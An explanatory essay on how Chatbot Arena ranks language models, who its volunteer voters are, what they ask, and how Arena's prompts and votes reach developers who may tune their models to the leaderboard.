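# Tuning language models to the prompts of Chatbot Arena's volunteers

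## How Arena ranks models and why developers tune for it

Chatbot Arena is a public website where volunteers compare AI models. A visitor types a request, two language models answer it with their names hidden, and the visitor picks the better answer. The site uses millions of these choices to rank the models, and the AI industry follows the ranking closely. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started the site in 2023. It was later renamed LMArena, and it has been called Arena since January 2026.

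Before Arena, researchers mostly compared language models on fixed sets of questions, many of them multiple-choice. But people use chatbots for more open-ended tasks, such as drafting a letter or fixing a program. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the main critical study of Arena, credits the site with filling that gap, since anyone can submit a new question at any time.

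Developers test unreleased models on Arena, receive part of the conversations and can train on them. So the prompts used to measure the models also help to shape them. The ranking alone can't show whether a model is getting better for everybody or mainly better at pleasing the people who visit Arena.

### From a prompt to a score

Arena calls each comparison a battle. A volunteer types a request, such as rewording a complaint to her landlord, and sees answers from two unnamed models. She can send the same pair follow-up messages, then vote for one, call a tie or reject both. Once she votes, the names appear, and Arena draws two new models for her next message, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*. One of the two models, but never both, may be an unreleased model under a code name.

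Arena also lets people pick models by name and talk to them, but its *FAQ* says the ranking counts only votes that people cast before they know which model is which. Arena doesn't pay voters. In June 2025 the company, writing as LMArena, argued that this is a strength because people who bring their own questions out of interest judge answers better than hired labellers do.

The obvious way to combine the votes would be to work out the share of battles that each model wins. As Singh and colleagues point out, this ignores the strength of the opposition, and a model that had met only weak rivals would look better than it is. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model instead. This is a statistical model that gives every competitor a single strength number and chooses the numbers that best fit all the wins and losses together. It is a close relative of the Elo ratings used in chess. On the usual Elo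 scale, with $S_i$ for the Arena score of model *i*, the chance that *i* beats *j* is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(S_j - S_i)/400}}$$

A model's expected win rate against another depends only on the difference between their scores, so adding 1,000 points to every score would not change it. A lead of 11 points means winning about 51.6% of battles, a lead of 50 points about 57%, and a lead of 100 points about 64%. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76% of the time, even if A and C have never been paired in a battle.

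A model 50 points ahead still loses more than four battles in ten, and small leads take many votes to establish. Arena lists a model once its rating has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. By a rough calculation (treating votes as independent, ignoring ties and taking the opponent's score as known), 1,000 votes against an equal opponent leave a 95% margin of about 22 points either way. Telling an 11-point lead from no lead takes nearly 4,000 votes. Arena publishes such margins next to its scores and marks the resulting ties, but people who quote a model's rank don't always include them.

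Arena also deliberately puts new and leading models in more battles than the rest, partly because visitors want to see them. It then reweights the battles when it computes scores, so the extra appearances should not help or hurt a model. That seems right, but the reweighting corrects only for which models meet, not for the prompts or the people judging the answers.

### Three ways to rise

What the votes estimate, then, is an average over Arena's own prompts and voters. Write $w_{ij}(x,v)$ for the chance that voter *v* prefers model *i*'s answer to model *j*'s on prompt *x*. The overall win rate is

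$$W_{ij} = \sum_{x,v} p(x,v)\, w_{ij}(x,v)$$

where $p(x,v)$ is the share of battles in which that sort of voter sends that sort of prompt. The Bradley-Terry calculation turns these win rates into scores. There is no term anywhere for the requests that people send to chatbots at work, or for people who have never heard of Arena, except in so far as Arena's crowd happens to resemble them.

A developer can therefore gain points in three ways. It can improve the model generally, which raises $w$ nearly everywhere. It can make the model better at the requests that Arena's volunteers send most often. Or it can give the model's answers a length, layout or tone that the voters like, even where the content is no better.

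An invented example shows how much a request's share of Arena's prompts affects a model's score. Two models start with equal ratings. One then improves only on a kind of request that makes up 70% of the prompts, so it wins 60% of those battles and still wins 50% of the rest. Its overall win rate rises to 57%, which is worth about 49 points. Suppose instead that it becomes hopeless at a kind of request that makes up 1% of the prompts and loses all of those battles. Its rating would fall by only three or four points, even though the model would become useless to someone whose job consists entirely of that request.

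Tuning a model to suit Arena's prompts or voters isn't cheating in itself. If the volunteers' requests and preferences match everybody else's, a model that suits them will suit everybody. How far that holds depends on who the volunteers are and what they type.

LMArena reported in 2025 that around 70% of each month's prompts were fresh, and concluded that no model could predict or plan for its test. Fresh prompts guard well against models memorising the questions, but less well against a developer who learns the prompt distribution, meaning the kinds of request people send and the share each kind takes. For example, a new request for a complaint to a landlord will look a lot like earlier ones. Arena also corrects for part of the voters' taste with style control, a statistical adjustment that estimates how much length and formatting add to a score and removes that amount.

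### How a vote becomes training material

Developers build a language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to continue text from an enormous general collection. Then comes post-training, which shapes how it answers users: how long it goes on, what tone it takes, what it declines to do. One common ingredient of post-training is preference data, which consists of prompts with two or more answers and a record of which answer a person preferred. Many developers use such data to build a reward model. This is a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a number for how much people would like that answer. Its training pushes the number up for the answers that people chose and down for the ones they passed over, usually by way of the formula

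$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

where $r(x,a)$ is the reward model's number for answer *a* to prompt *x*. This is Bradley-Terry again, with answers in place of models and a different choice of units. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high numbers. (Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the pairs directly.)

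Each Arena battle produces such a record, consisting of a prompt, two answers and a choice. If a developer trains a reward model on many of these records, the reward model learns which answers Arena's voters prefer on Arena's prompts. A language model trained with that reward model may then move along all three routes at once, in proportions that nobody chose. A developer can also tune for Arena without training on any battles, by trying several versions of a model on the site and keeping the one that scores best. LMArena told its volunteers in 2025 that their preferences had already changed how developers train models and which models they release. This is useful evidence for the loop because the company presented it as good news, not as a complaint.

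### What a high place is worth

Arena began as a project of LMSYS, a research collective that also made the Vicuna chatbot. It got its own website in September 2024 because it had outgrown LMSYS, according to the collective's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024). Two Berkeley researchers, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, and their adviser Ion Stoica turned it into a company in April 2025 (The Next Web, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar*, 2026). When Arena dropped the "LM" from its name on 28 January 2026, it claimed more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries.

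Five months later the figure had doubled. In *$100M in eight months*, a post of 29 June 2026, Angelopoulos counted over 10 million monthly visitors, more than 700 million conversations and more than 82 million votes. The Next Web reported just over 10 million votes the same day, probably confusing votes with visitors. Angelopoulos's figures give roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, although some conversations took place in modes without voting. When Arena celebrated 3 million votes in April 2025, it had shown visitors tens of millions of pairings. Most pairings had therefore ended without a vote, and the ranking rested on the minority of visitors who voted.

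The Romanian business site StartupCafe reported a new $200 million funding round that values Arena at $3.1 billion (*„Unicornul” Arena, co-fondat de românul Ion Stoica, atrage 200 milioane dolari finanțare*).

Publicity is a developer's most visible reward for a high ranking. The Next Web noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite Arena rankings when they launch models. Commentators also use the ranking to decide what deserves attention. When OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT in spring 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog about language models, told his readers that the new version had just reached second place on Arena, "so this really is an update worth knowing about."

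Testing a model on Arena can also publicize it before launch. Google tested an image model there under the code name "Nano Banana". When the model came out as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image in August 2025, Arena put the code name first in its announcement and invited visitors to try the model on the site.

The financial value of a rank is harder to estimate. Developers who cite Arena in an announcement expect somebody to care, but the citation doesn't show whether customers switch models as a result. Still, model developers and other firms now pay Arena for evaluations at a rate of about $100 million a year, which suggests that developers think the rankings matter. Singh and colleagues describe the site's influence on the press, the industry and academic research as enormous. They also invoke Goodhart's law, the warning that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target.

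### The Leaderboard Illusion and its authors

Much of what outsiders know about developers' behaviour on Arena comes from that one study. Singh and colleagues combined several sets of records, covering about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, and audited the period from January 2024 to April 2025. They argued that a few large companies had privately tested many versions of their models and published only the best, and that these companies had received far more of Arena's data than others. They also argued that training on such data improves results in Arena-like tests, and that Arena had quietly retired many models in ways that made the scores less reliable. About 1.9 million of the battles come from records without prompts, so the study is more reliable on how often each company's models appeared than on what the volunteers were asking.

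Singh and colleagues are not neutral, because nine of the thirteen are affiliated with organizations that have models on Arena. Eight work at Cohere or its research lab, and the ninth has a post at the Allen Institute for AI. The rest come from universities, including Princeton, Stanford and MIT. Singh and colleagues disclose Cohere's submissions and explain that the study grew out of them. While Cohere was testing a model called Aya Expanse in late 2024, they noticed that it seemed to appear in fewer battles than its proprietary rivals. They wrote to Arena in November and learned from the exchange that some providers were privately testing several variants. Cohere then entered private variants of its own to measure how much the practice helped.

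Such a grievance is a reason to check the numbers carefully, but hardly a reason to dismiss them. A company with no models on the site would probably not have noticed the problem. *The Leaderboard Illusion* was later accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences. That version dropped the names of Meta, Google and OpenAI from the abstract but kept the estimates.

Arena, which has a commercial interest in the dispute, published a point-by-point reply. It called some of the recommendations constructive, and promised to state its rules on testing unreleased models more explicitly and to mark which models it had retired. It rejected six of the claims as factually wrong. One disagreement was over how many points private testing can add to a score. Arena attributed to the paper a figure of 100 or more, and put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes,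 shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

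## Who writes the prompts and what they ask

Chatbot Arena's volunteers are self-selected. They decide for themselves whether to visit, what to type and whether to vote, rather than being sampled from the public. They may still resemble the public, but the process doesn't guarantee it.

### From the public to the votes

Before someone's needs can affect the ranking, she has to hear of Arena and decide to visit. She then starts one battle or a hundred, chooses what to type in each, and votes or leaves without voting. Each step works as a filter. If $p(x,v)$ is again the share of counted battles in which a voter of type *v* sends a prompt of kind *x*, then

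$$p(x,v) \propto N_v \, h_v \, a_v \, b_v \, q_v(x) \, c_v(x)$$

where $N_v$ is the number of people of that type, $h_v$ the share of them who have heard of Arena, $a_v$ the share of those who visit, $b_v$ the number of battles each visitor starts, $q_v(x)$ the share of those battles that she spends on prompts of kind *x*, and $c_v(x)$ the chance that she votes at the end. Because the factors multiply, a group that is twice as likely to hear of the site, twice as likely to visit after hearing of it and twice as active there gets eight times the weight.

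Suppose AI hobbyists are 5% of the public and 20 times as likely as other people to visit Chatbot Arena. Out of 10,000 people, 500 are hobbyists. If 20% of them visit, along with 1% of the other 9,500 people, the site gets 100 hobbyists and 95 others, so hobbyists are about 51% of the visitors. If each hobbyist also casts three times as many votes as each other visitor, hobbyists cast about 76% of the votes.

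Hobbyists' large share of the votes distorts the ranking only if they want something different from other people. In an invented example where every vote is honest, model A wins 60% of its battles against model B when a hobbyist votes and 45% when anyone else does. Among the whole public, A would win just under 46% of the time and trail B by about 30 rating points. With one vote per Arena visitor, A wins almost 53% of the time and leads by about 19 points. The hobbyists' extra votes increase that lead to about 45 points. Arena's published error margins wouldn't show the problem, because they measure how much a score might change with another batch of votes from the same crowd.

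### Who turns up and who comes back

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) predicted in *Chatbot Arena* that the site would mainly attract "LLM hobbyists and researchers" (LLM means large language model). They warned that its prompts might not match the way people use models in finished products or specialised fields. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had already stated as fact in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* that most users were hobbyists and researchers. That paper accompanied the release of a million conversations from April to August 2023, some from battles and the rest from chats with models that visitors had picked. Neither paper gives survey figures to support the claim, but the researchers ran the site and had little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses.

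Arena's team attracted visitors by publishing new rankings and giving free access to dozens of models. Chiang and colleagues saw the number of votes jump whenever they added models or updated the ranking. People who don't follow AI news would miss most of these additions and updates.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) offers better evidence on who votes, from an analysis of Arena's public log of 1.8 million battles between May 2023 and August 2024. The log identifies voters only by a scrambled code for their network address, so an office can look like one voter and a person with a phone and a laptop can look like two. Only 6% of addresses appeared over a period of a month or longer, but they cast 29% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied most closely. They averaged about 15 votes each, compared with two or three for the rest. The most active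 1% of addresses cast 22%.

Voters with at least ten earlier votes were also about 2.6 percentage points more likely than others to reject both answers as bad when judging the same pair of models in the same month. The mix of voters may also change from week to week. On 7 August 2024, the day after a new top-rated OpenAI model first appeared, traffic rose from about 5,800 battles a day to 7,500, and the share of voters rejecting both answers rose by nearly nine percentage points on pairs of older, unchanged models. The launch may have attracted more demanding voters, but the log isn't enough to confirm this.

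None of this visibly changed which model won. Chen and colleagues followed pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. On these pairs, the share of votes rejecting both answers rose by about 14 points between January and mid-August 2024, but among voters who picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat to within about two points. Because the ranking depends on which model wins, this suggests that the order of the models can hold despite a lot of turnover among voters. But one group of Arena visitors was replacing another, and the log has no data on people who never visit. Chen and colleagues also point out that a pooled average can hide opposite changes in individual pairs.

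The last filter is the vote. LMArena told visitors not to feel pressured to vote if they were unsure which answer was better. That probably improves the quality of the votes, but it also means that questions whose answers visitors can't judge get fewer votes. Someone who asks two models to interpret her blood test may have no idea which one is right and leave without voting.

### Arena's case for its breadth

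Arena's volunteers are a narrow group compared with the public, but a very broad one compared with the people who supplied earlier preference data. Chiang and colleagues list 143 people behind a large dataset from Anthropic and 13,500 behind OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. Arena had votes from about 90,000 people in 149 languages by January 2024. LMArena said in 2025 that its volunteers include subject-matter experts whom no labelling firm could hire. It gave no count, but the claim is plausible, because a physicist who would be unlikely to sign up for paid labelling might well try out new models in the evening.

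The founders also tested whether the crowd votes sensibly. They had graduate students at Berkeley rejudge a random sample of battles without knowing which model was which. The students checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. This is decent agreement for unpaid volunteers. However, because the students judged only prompts that the crowd had already chosen, the test doesn't show whether the crowd asks the questions that other people need answered.

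Self-selection can also weaken as a site grows. If hobbyists in the example above were only five times as likely to visit as other people, they would make up about 21% of visitors instead of 51%. The founders wrote about hobbyists when Arena was a university project that collected one or two thousand votes a day. Arena is now a company with over 10 million monthly visitors, who may well be a more ordinary crowd. A recent survey of them would be useful.

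### Questions that test a model

Even a representative set of visitors could produce an unrepresentative set of prompts, because people come to Arena to compare models. At work, a person asks a chatbot for something she doesn't have, such as a draft or a bug fix, but in a battle she has to decide which of two answers is better. A puzzle whose answer she already knows suits that purpose, because she can mark it quickly and it exposes the weaker model. A well-known example is "How many r's are there in strawberry?" Anyone can count the letters without a chatbot, but language models, which process text in chunks longer than a letter, often got the answer wrong.

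Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4's lead over the open model Llama-2-70b-chat depended heavily on the topic of the prompt. They gave both models 30 prompts from each of several topics and used a newer version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won about 97% of the time on Python game programming and 87% on C and C++ programs that run several tasks at once. It won only 58% on travel itineraries and 53% on film recommendations, so a visitor who asks about films learns very little about which model is stronger. The samples are small and the judge is closely related to one of the models, but neither problem could easily produce such a large difference between topics.

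The choice of topic also has a large effect on scores. On Arena's scale, a 97% win rate is a lead of nearly 600 points, and a 53% win rate is a lead of about 23. If visitors sent only requests to program games, GPT-4 would look far ahead, and if they sent only requests for films, the two models would look almost equal, though both rankings would be correct for the prompts they were based on.

It is less clear how common test questions are on Arena. Singh and colleagues suspect that a user base leaning towards developers poses too many puzzles and maths problems. They mention that an early release of 33,000 Arena conversations contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. This is weak evidence of a skew, because most ordinary users probably also ask more about *Star Trek* than Chaucer.

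Conversation lengths are more informative. Battles averaged 1.3 turns in the data of Chiang and colleagues, where a turn is one message and its answer. The average was 2.0 turns in LMSYS-Chat-1M, which includes visitors' chats with a single model. Of the battles Chen and colleagues studied, 86% ended after a single prompt. People who need help with a task often have to explain, correct and ask again, while one exchange is usually enough for a test. The format may also shorten conversations, because a vote ends the battle.

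### What the prompts are about

Arena's founders published two very different breakdowns of the topics their visitors ask about. For the earlier one, Zheng and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 English conversations and dropped prompts of fewer than 32 or more than 1,536 characters. They converted each remaining prompt into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and used an algorithm to sort the prompts into 20 groups. GPT-4 then summarised the 100 prompts nearest the centre of each group. Zheng and colleagues say the majority of questions are about coding and software, and they assign five of the 20 groups to that subject. (They may mean only that it is the largest subject, since five groups of average size would hold a quarter of the prompts.) Three other groups consisted of unsafe requests. They caution that the breakdown may not reflect real-world topics,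 partly because some groups were full of near-identical prompts that visitors may have submitted by script.

The later map covers only battles. Chiang and colleagues used an algorithm to find clusters of at least 32 similar prompts, and it found 600. The largest contained about 1% of the prompts, and most contained less than 0.5%. They concluded that the prompts are diverse, with a long tail of small topics.

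That conclusion depends heavily on how finely the algorithm divides the prompts. Python game programming, basic Python, C and C++ programming, and database queries are separate clusters, each with 0.2% or 0.3% of the prompts. A subject could make up half of all prompts and still not appear as a large cluster if the algorithm split it into enough small ones. The 600 clusters show that Arena's visitors ask about many subjects, but programmers could still be over-represented.

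Later records suggest that technical requests were common, but that many prompts were of other kinds. Arena marks prompts in its log that involve code or maths, and an AI labeller has tagged each prompt for complexity, problem-solving and other signs of difficulty. The counts published by Chen and colleagues imply that at least 44% of the English prompts they studied, from May 2023 to August 2024, were not labelled for code, maths, complexity or problem-solving.

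*ThoughtTrace* (2026), a dataset of everyday conversations with chatbots, provides a comparison with ordinary use. Its labellers sorted the conversations into 36 topics. Business and finance made up 9.3%, travel 9.0%, lifestyle 8.9% and food 8.4%. Technology and software made up only 5.3%, less than relationships (6.2%) or health (5.5%). Coding is the leading subject on the Arena map, so the people in *ThoughtTrace* seem to be a different population with different needs.

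The comparison is rough because the categories don't match. Planning a travel itinerary accounts for 0.4% of Arena's prompts on the finer map, against 9.0% for travel in *ThoughtTrace*, but Arena's visitors may have asked about visas or hotels in clusters with other names. A request for a spreadsheet formula could count as software in one scheme and as business in the other. Zheng and colleagues also set a 32-character minimum, which may well have removed many everyday questions and left a larger share of code, since the median prompt in *ThoughtTrace* is only 13 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), or roughly 50 characters. People who contribute to a research dataset have also selected themselves, though probably in a different way from people who like comparing models.

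Another problem is that the coding-heavy map dates from 2023, when chatbots were new and many of their users everywhere were technical. Zheng and colleagues cite Rand Fishkin's analysis of ChatGPT sessions from that year, which put programming help at 30% of use. Arena's early visitors look much less unusual against that figure. Arena's prompts do seem to lean towards technical questions compared with everyday use in 2026, but measuring by how much would require a study that sorts recent prompts from both sources into the same categories.

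### Length and language

At the time of the study by Singh and colleagues, Arena capped prompts at 12,000 characters, or about 2,000 English words. That was enough for a letter or a short program but not for most contracts, long reports or large pieces of software, so handling documents of that size badly could not lower a model's score. Few visitors would have come near the limit anyway, since the average prompt in the data of Chiang and colleagues was 95 tokens, or about 70 words.

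English's share of the prompts has fallen a great deal. Chiang and colleagues counted 77% of the conversations up to January 2024 as English and 5% as Chinese, with no other language reaching 2%. Chen and colleagues' counts up to August 2024, mostly of conversations from that year, come to 57% English, 11% Chinese and 9% Russian. Singh and colleagues tracked monthly shares from April 2023 to January 2025, but their figures are inconsistent. In one place they say English fell from over 80% of prompts to nearly 50%. In another they say other languages rose from 23.9% to 43.5%, which would mean English fell from about 76% to 56%.

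Russian rose from 1% of prompts in April 2023 to 8.8% a year later and 15.7% in December 2024. Chinese rose from 5–7% during 2023 to 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a separate Chinese ranking, but fell back to 6.2% by January 2025. If the new ranking caused the surge, Arena's product decisions affect which prompts the models receive. Singh and colleagues also cite Arena's finding that maths, coding and longer conversations were taking up a growing share.

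These shifts can change scores even when the models stay the same. If two models are evenly matched except in Russian, where one wins 60% of the battles, that model leads by less than one point when Russian makes up 1% of the prompts and by about 11 points when it makes up 15.7%.

A changing mix of prompts also causes trouble when Arena retires a model, because that model's record comes entirely from the old mix. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models, two kinds of task and 2,000 battles. One task dominated the first half and the other dominated the second. They gave each pair of models different odds on each task, so that model B, for example, beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the final order of the four models, and B and C ranked higher than they should have. Because they chose the odds themselves,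 the simulation shows that the effect is possible but not how often it has changed Arena's actual ranking.

### How often the same prompts return

Many Arena prompts recur from month to month, so a developer can gain from studying earlier ones. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-turn conversations that reached Cohere's models through Arena between November 2024 and April 2025. They used Cohere's own traffic because the datasets that Arena shares have already had duplicates removed. Removing the repeats shrank the collection by 20.14% on average, and by 26.5% in March 2025, the month with the highest share. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. The figure rose to 9% when they also counted prompts with almost identical meaning, as measured by a Cohere similarity model.

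Cohere sees only part of Arena's traffic, and the repeat rates in its data could be too high or too low. A battle between two Cohere models sends Cohere the same prompt twice, and Cohere was running extra variants in March, so the study itself may have caused some of that month's repeats unless the researchers filtered them out. But Cohere can detect a repeat only if the prompt reaches one of its models both times. The share of all Arena prompts that come back the following month is therefore probably higher than 7.3%.

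Prompts marked in Arena's log as recurring very often account for about 9% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied. Voters rejected both answers in 11% of the battles over these prompts, compared with 18% of the rest. The recurring prompts may be easier (Chiang and colleagues found visitors who typed "hi" a hundred times), or developers may have made sure their models handle them well.

LMArena's figure of about 70% fresh prompts a month is compatible with all this. The other 30% would be more repetition than Singh and colleagues found, although LMArena doesn't define "fresh". The two groups disagree about whether a developer can still plan for the test.

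Repeated prompts are easy to plan for. Suppose a developer has already seen 9% of next month's prompts and raises its win rate on them from 50% to 60%. Its overall win rate rises to 50.9%, which adds about six rating points. If the developer has seen 30% of the prompts, the same improvement adds about 21 points. The 60% is invented, and the 9% is the share of December's prompts that came back in January, which may differ from the share of January's prompts that were old. Still, these calculations suggest that exact repeats could produce a modest gain but couldn't move a weak model to the top of the leaderboard.

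A company can probably gain more by training for the kinds of request and the languages that are common on Arena, since that also helps with new prompts. A company that noticed Russian's share passing 8% in the spring of 2024 could have added more Russian to its training before the share reached 15.7% in December. Because the mix keeps changing, prompts from 2023 would have been a poor guide by then. Singh and colleagues argue that the real advantage comes from a large and continuing supply of recent prompts.

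## How prompts and votes reach developers

Chatbot Arena's prompts and votes reach developers in four ways: as requests to their own servers, as data that Arena returns after a private test, as public datasets and, since September 2025, through a paid service.

Some of these channels give developers only prompts, while others also give them votes. A developer needs the votes and both answers to learn which answers the volunteers prefer.

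### Requests to a developer's servers

Most well-known proprietary models run only on servers that their developer owns or rents. When Arena draws one for a battle, it sends the volunteer's prompt to those servers and displays the answer. The developer can keep every such prompt as soon as it arrives, along with its model's answer, but doesn't see the rival answer or the vote. A follow-up message suggests that the volunteer hasn't voted yet, but it is weak evidence of which answer she prefers.

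Singh and colleagues found 567,319 entries from Arena in Cohere's own log. Arena's policy at the time also let a developer request 20% of the data from battles involving its models, and Cohere received 43,729 battles this way, with the complete conversations and votes. The log was about 13 times as large but didn't include votes. This ratio is rough, because the log includes empty records and traffic to three private variants, and the two sets cover slightly different models. But even without the 20% limit, Cohere would have received only about 219,000 battles. The log was probably much larger partly because many volunteers leave without voting.

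Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, often don't receive data through this channel. If another company hosts the model for Arena, that company receives the requests. The model's developer then has to use public data or ask Arena for its 20%.

Prompts are useful to developers even without votes. A developer can have several of its own models answer them, then pay people to choose the best answer or let a reward model choose. Singh and colleagues point out that a developer can also adjust its training data to match the mix of requests on Arena, or generate artificial prompts that resemble the real ones. Either of these last two methods could tune a model to Arena without putting any Arena conversations in its training data, so a search of that data for copied prompts would find nothing.

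### What Arena hands over

Developers can get votes only from Arena itself, and its written limits on sharing them have loosened. The first policy dates from March 2024. Under the version updated that May (LMSYS, 2024), developers who privately tested a model received its rating and "samples of up to 20% of the votes". They could also request early access to data that would help them improve their models, but only for battles involving those models and only if LMSYS would later release the data to everyone.

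LMSYS planned to publish 20% of all votes, with the prompts and both answers. It held back the rest to reduce the risk that developers would overfit, improving their models on Arena's prompts but not elsewhere. So a private test gave a developer a head start of perhaps a few months, but not permanent exclusive access to the votes.

LMArena's (2025) policy of 8 September 2025 includes neither the 20% limit nor the promise of later publication. LMArena wrote that it shares conversation data from private tests with developers "to help them improve their models", and that it periodically shares "portions" of its data with the community. Arena (2026) kept both statements in its policy of 30 April 2026. "Conversation data" is vaguer than "votes", since it could mean prompts and answers alone. Arena may still apply a limit in practice, but neither volunteers nor rival developers can tell from the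 policy whether it does.

Anyone can use the public datasets, including universities that have never had a model on the site. According to Arena's *FAQ*, they contain the text of prompts, the votes and the names of the paired models, but not full conversation logs. If that means the answers are left out, the datasets are less useful for training than the ones LMSYS promised in 2024, because developers can't train a reward model on votes without the two answers being compared.

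Public data also arrives late and incomplete. The public battles that Singh and colleagues collected ended in August 2024, while Cohere's log ran to April 2025. Most of those public battles came without prompts, showing only which models met, who won, and the language and type of task. (Singh and colleagues left out some other public releases that lacked the details they needed.)

None of this proves that a particular company trains on Arena's conversations. Singh and colleagues think developers are probably using the data, but they infer this from the high stakes, not from company records. In a January 2026 press release, LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI as customers that were using its evaluations to improve their models. LMArena should know what its customers want, although it was also advertising its product. A company can also use an evaluation without training on Arena's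 data, for example by learning that its model is weak at database queries and fixing the problem with other data. It is fairly safe to conclude that Arena's results guide these companies' work, but less certain that they train directly on its prompts and votes.

### Who receives how much

Singh and colleagues couldn't count the prompts each developer received, so they estimated each developer's share from the battle counts Arena published between January 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI's models accounted for 20.4% of the total and Google's for 19.2%. The researchers also sorted the 243 models into three groups, based on the licences Arena listed.

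| Group | Models | Share of the total | Average per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | 119 | 61.4% | 0.52% |
| Open-weight | 83 | 29.7% | 0.36% |
| Fully open-source | 41 | 8.9% | 0.22% |

(The number of proprietary models and the averages are calculated from the other figures.) The average proprietary model appeared about 1.4 times as often as the average open-weight one. That gap is much smaller than the shares of OpenAI and Google might suggest. Their shares were so large partly because they had many models on the site.

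The shares of the three groups add up to 100%, so they must be shares of appearances, with two appearances in every battle. Singh and colleagues also describe them as shares of the prompts, but both models in a battle receive the prompt, so the same prompt can go to two developers. With 20.4% of appearances, OpenAI's models could have received anything from 20.4% of the prompts, if they had only ever met each other, to 40.8%, if they had never met. If Arena paired models at random, a developer with a share $s$ of appearances would receive this share of the prompts:

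$$1 - (1 - s)^2$$

That comes to about 37% for OpenAI and 35% for Google, with about 8% of the prompts going to both. These figures are only a guide because Arena doesn't pair models at random, but they show that 20.4% is the minimum for OpenAI's share of these prompts.

The estimates are also uncertain because Arena appears to have removed battles with private variants from its published counts. If so, a developer that tested many variants received more prompts than its estimated share indicates. Battles with an open-weight model count towards its developer's share even if another company hosted the model and received the prompts, which can make the share too high. Meta's share could be too low or too high, because Meta tested many private variants and its public Llama models are open-weight.

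In its reply to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Arena disputed the figure for open models. It said Singh and colleagues had claimed that open-source models made up only 8.8%, and had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Google's Gemma. Arena put the correct share of open models at 40.9%. But Singh and colleagues count open-weight models in a separate group, and their two open groups add up to 38.6%. The remaining difference could easily come from the dates covered or from how each side classified a few licences.

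Arena and *The Leaderboard Illusion* hardly disagree about how often open models appeared. Arena groups models by whether people can download them, while the paper's most striking comparison groups them by who made them. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together had 62.8% of the data, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs (about 0.9%), including the Allen Institute for AI, Stanford, Princeton and Berkeley. A Llama model counts as open in Arena's comparison and as part of a large company's share in the paper's. Both comparisons are fair, but Arena's 40.9% figure for open models doesn't rebut the complaint that universities and non-profits receive very little.

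### Why the shares are unequal

A developer can collect more prompts and votes by entering more models. When Cohere ran private variants as a test, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three. This slightly more than threefold increase is what one would expect if each variant appeared about equally often. Two private variants are never paired in a battle, so each one brings in different battles.

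Private variants can also take up a lot of Arena's traffic. Under the policies of September 2025 and April 2026, Arena reserves only 20% of battles for pairs of public models, so up to 80% may include an unreleased one. Arena says that any developer may submit as many models as the site has room for, and that larger laboratories submit more because they build more. But a university lab with one model still can't collect prompts as fast as a company with ten.

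The sampling rate, the share of a day's battles in which a given model appears, also matters. To estimate it, Singh and colleagues collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025, about 150 a day, and asked the anonymous models who they were. The highest single-day rate for any one model was 34% for both Google and OpenAI, 22.0% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka, a smaller start-up. If 60 models were live and Arena paired them evenly, each would appear in 3.3% of battles. Reka's peak rate may therefore have been close to an equal share, and the peaks for Google and OpenAI were about ten times as high.

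The tenfold gap probably overstates the difference on a typical day. With 150 battles, chance alone can move a reading of 34% by about eight points either way. Singh and colleagues also took the maximum over every model and day, which tends to give higher figures to companies with many models because they have more chances of an unusually high reading. They criticise a similar problem when developers test many variants and publish the best score. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain a difference between 34% and 3.3%.

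Some of the highest rates went to private models. Meta's 17.9% was for a private variant called "gaia", which appeared in 27 of the 151 battles collected on 19 March 2025. Amazon's public Nova models peaked at between 4.0% and 4.9%, while one of its private variants reached 16.4%. A private test could therefore bring in far more prompts per day than a released model did.

Arena says it shows the best models more often, whichever company made them, to improve the experience for users. This is reasonable, since a site full of weak models would soon lose its volunteers. But the policy also sends more prompts to developers that already rank highly. If those prompts help a developer improve its next model, that model is more likely to rank highly too. Arena's reweighting can keep the extra appearances from distorting the scores, but it doesn't change how many prompts each developer receives.

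Singh and colleagues recommend a different rule, which Arena's founders had themselves proposed in their paper on the site. It favours the pairs of models whose relative strength is least certain:

$$P(a) \propto \sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_a}{n_a}} - \sqrt{\frac{\Sigma_a}{n_a + 1}}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the chance of drawing the pair of models $a$, $n_a$ is the number of battles between them so far, and $\Sigma_a$ measures how much the results of those battles vary. The right-hand side is how much one more battle should shrink the margin of error. If two pairs had equally variable results, Arena would draw the one with 100 battles about 31 times as often as the one with 1,000. A new model from a university would get as much traffic as a new model from Google, as long as their results were equally uncertain. Singh and colleagues saw no evidence that Arena was using this rule.

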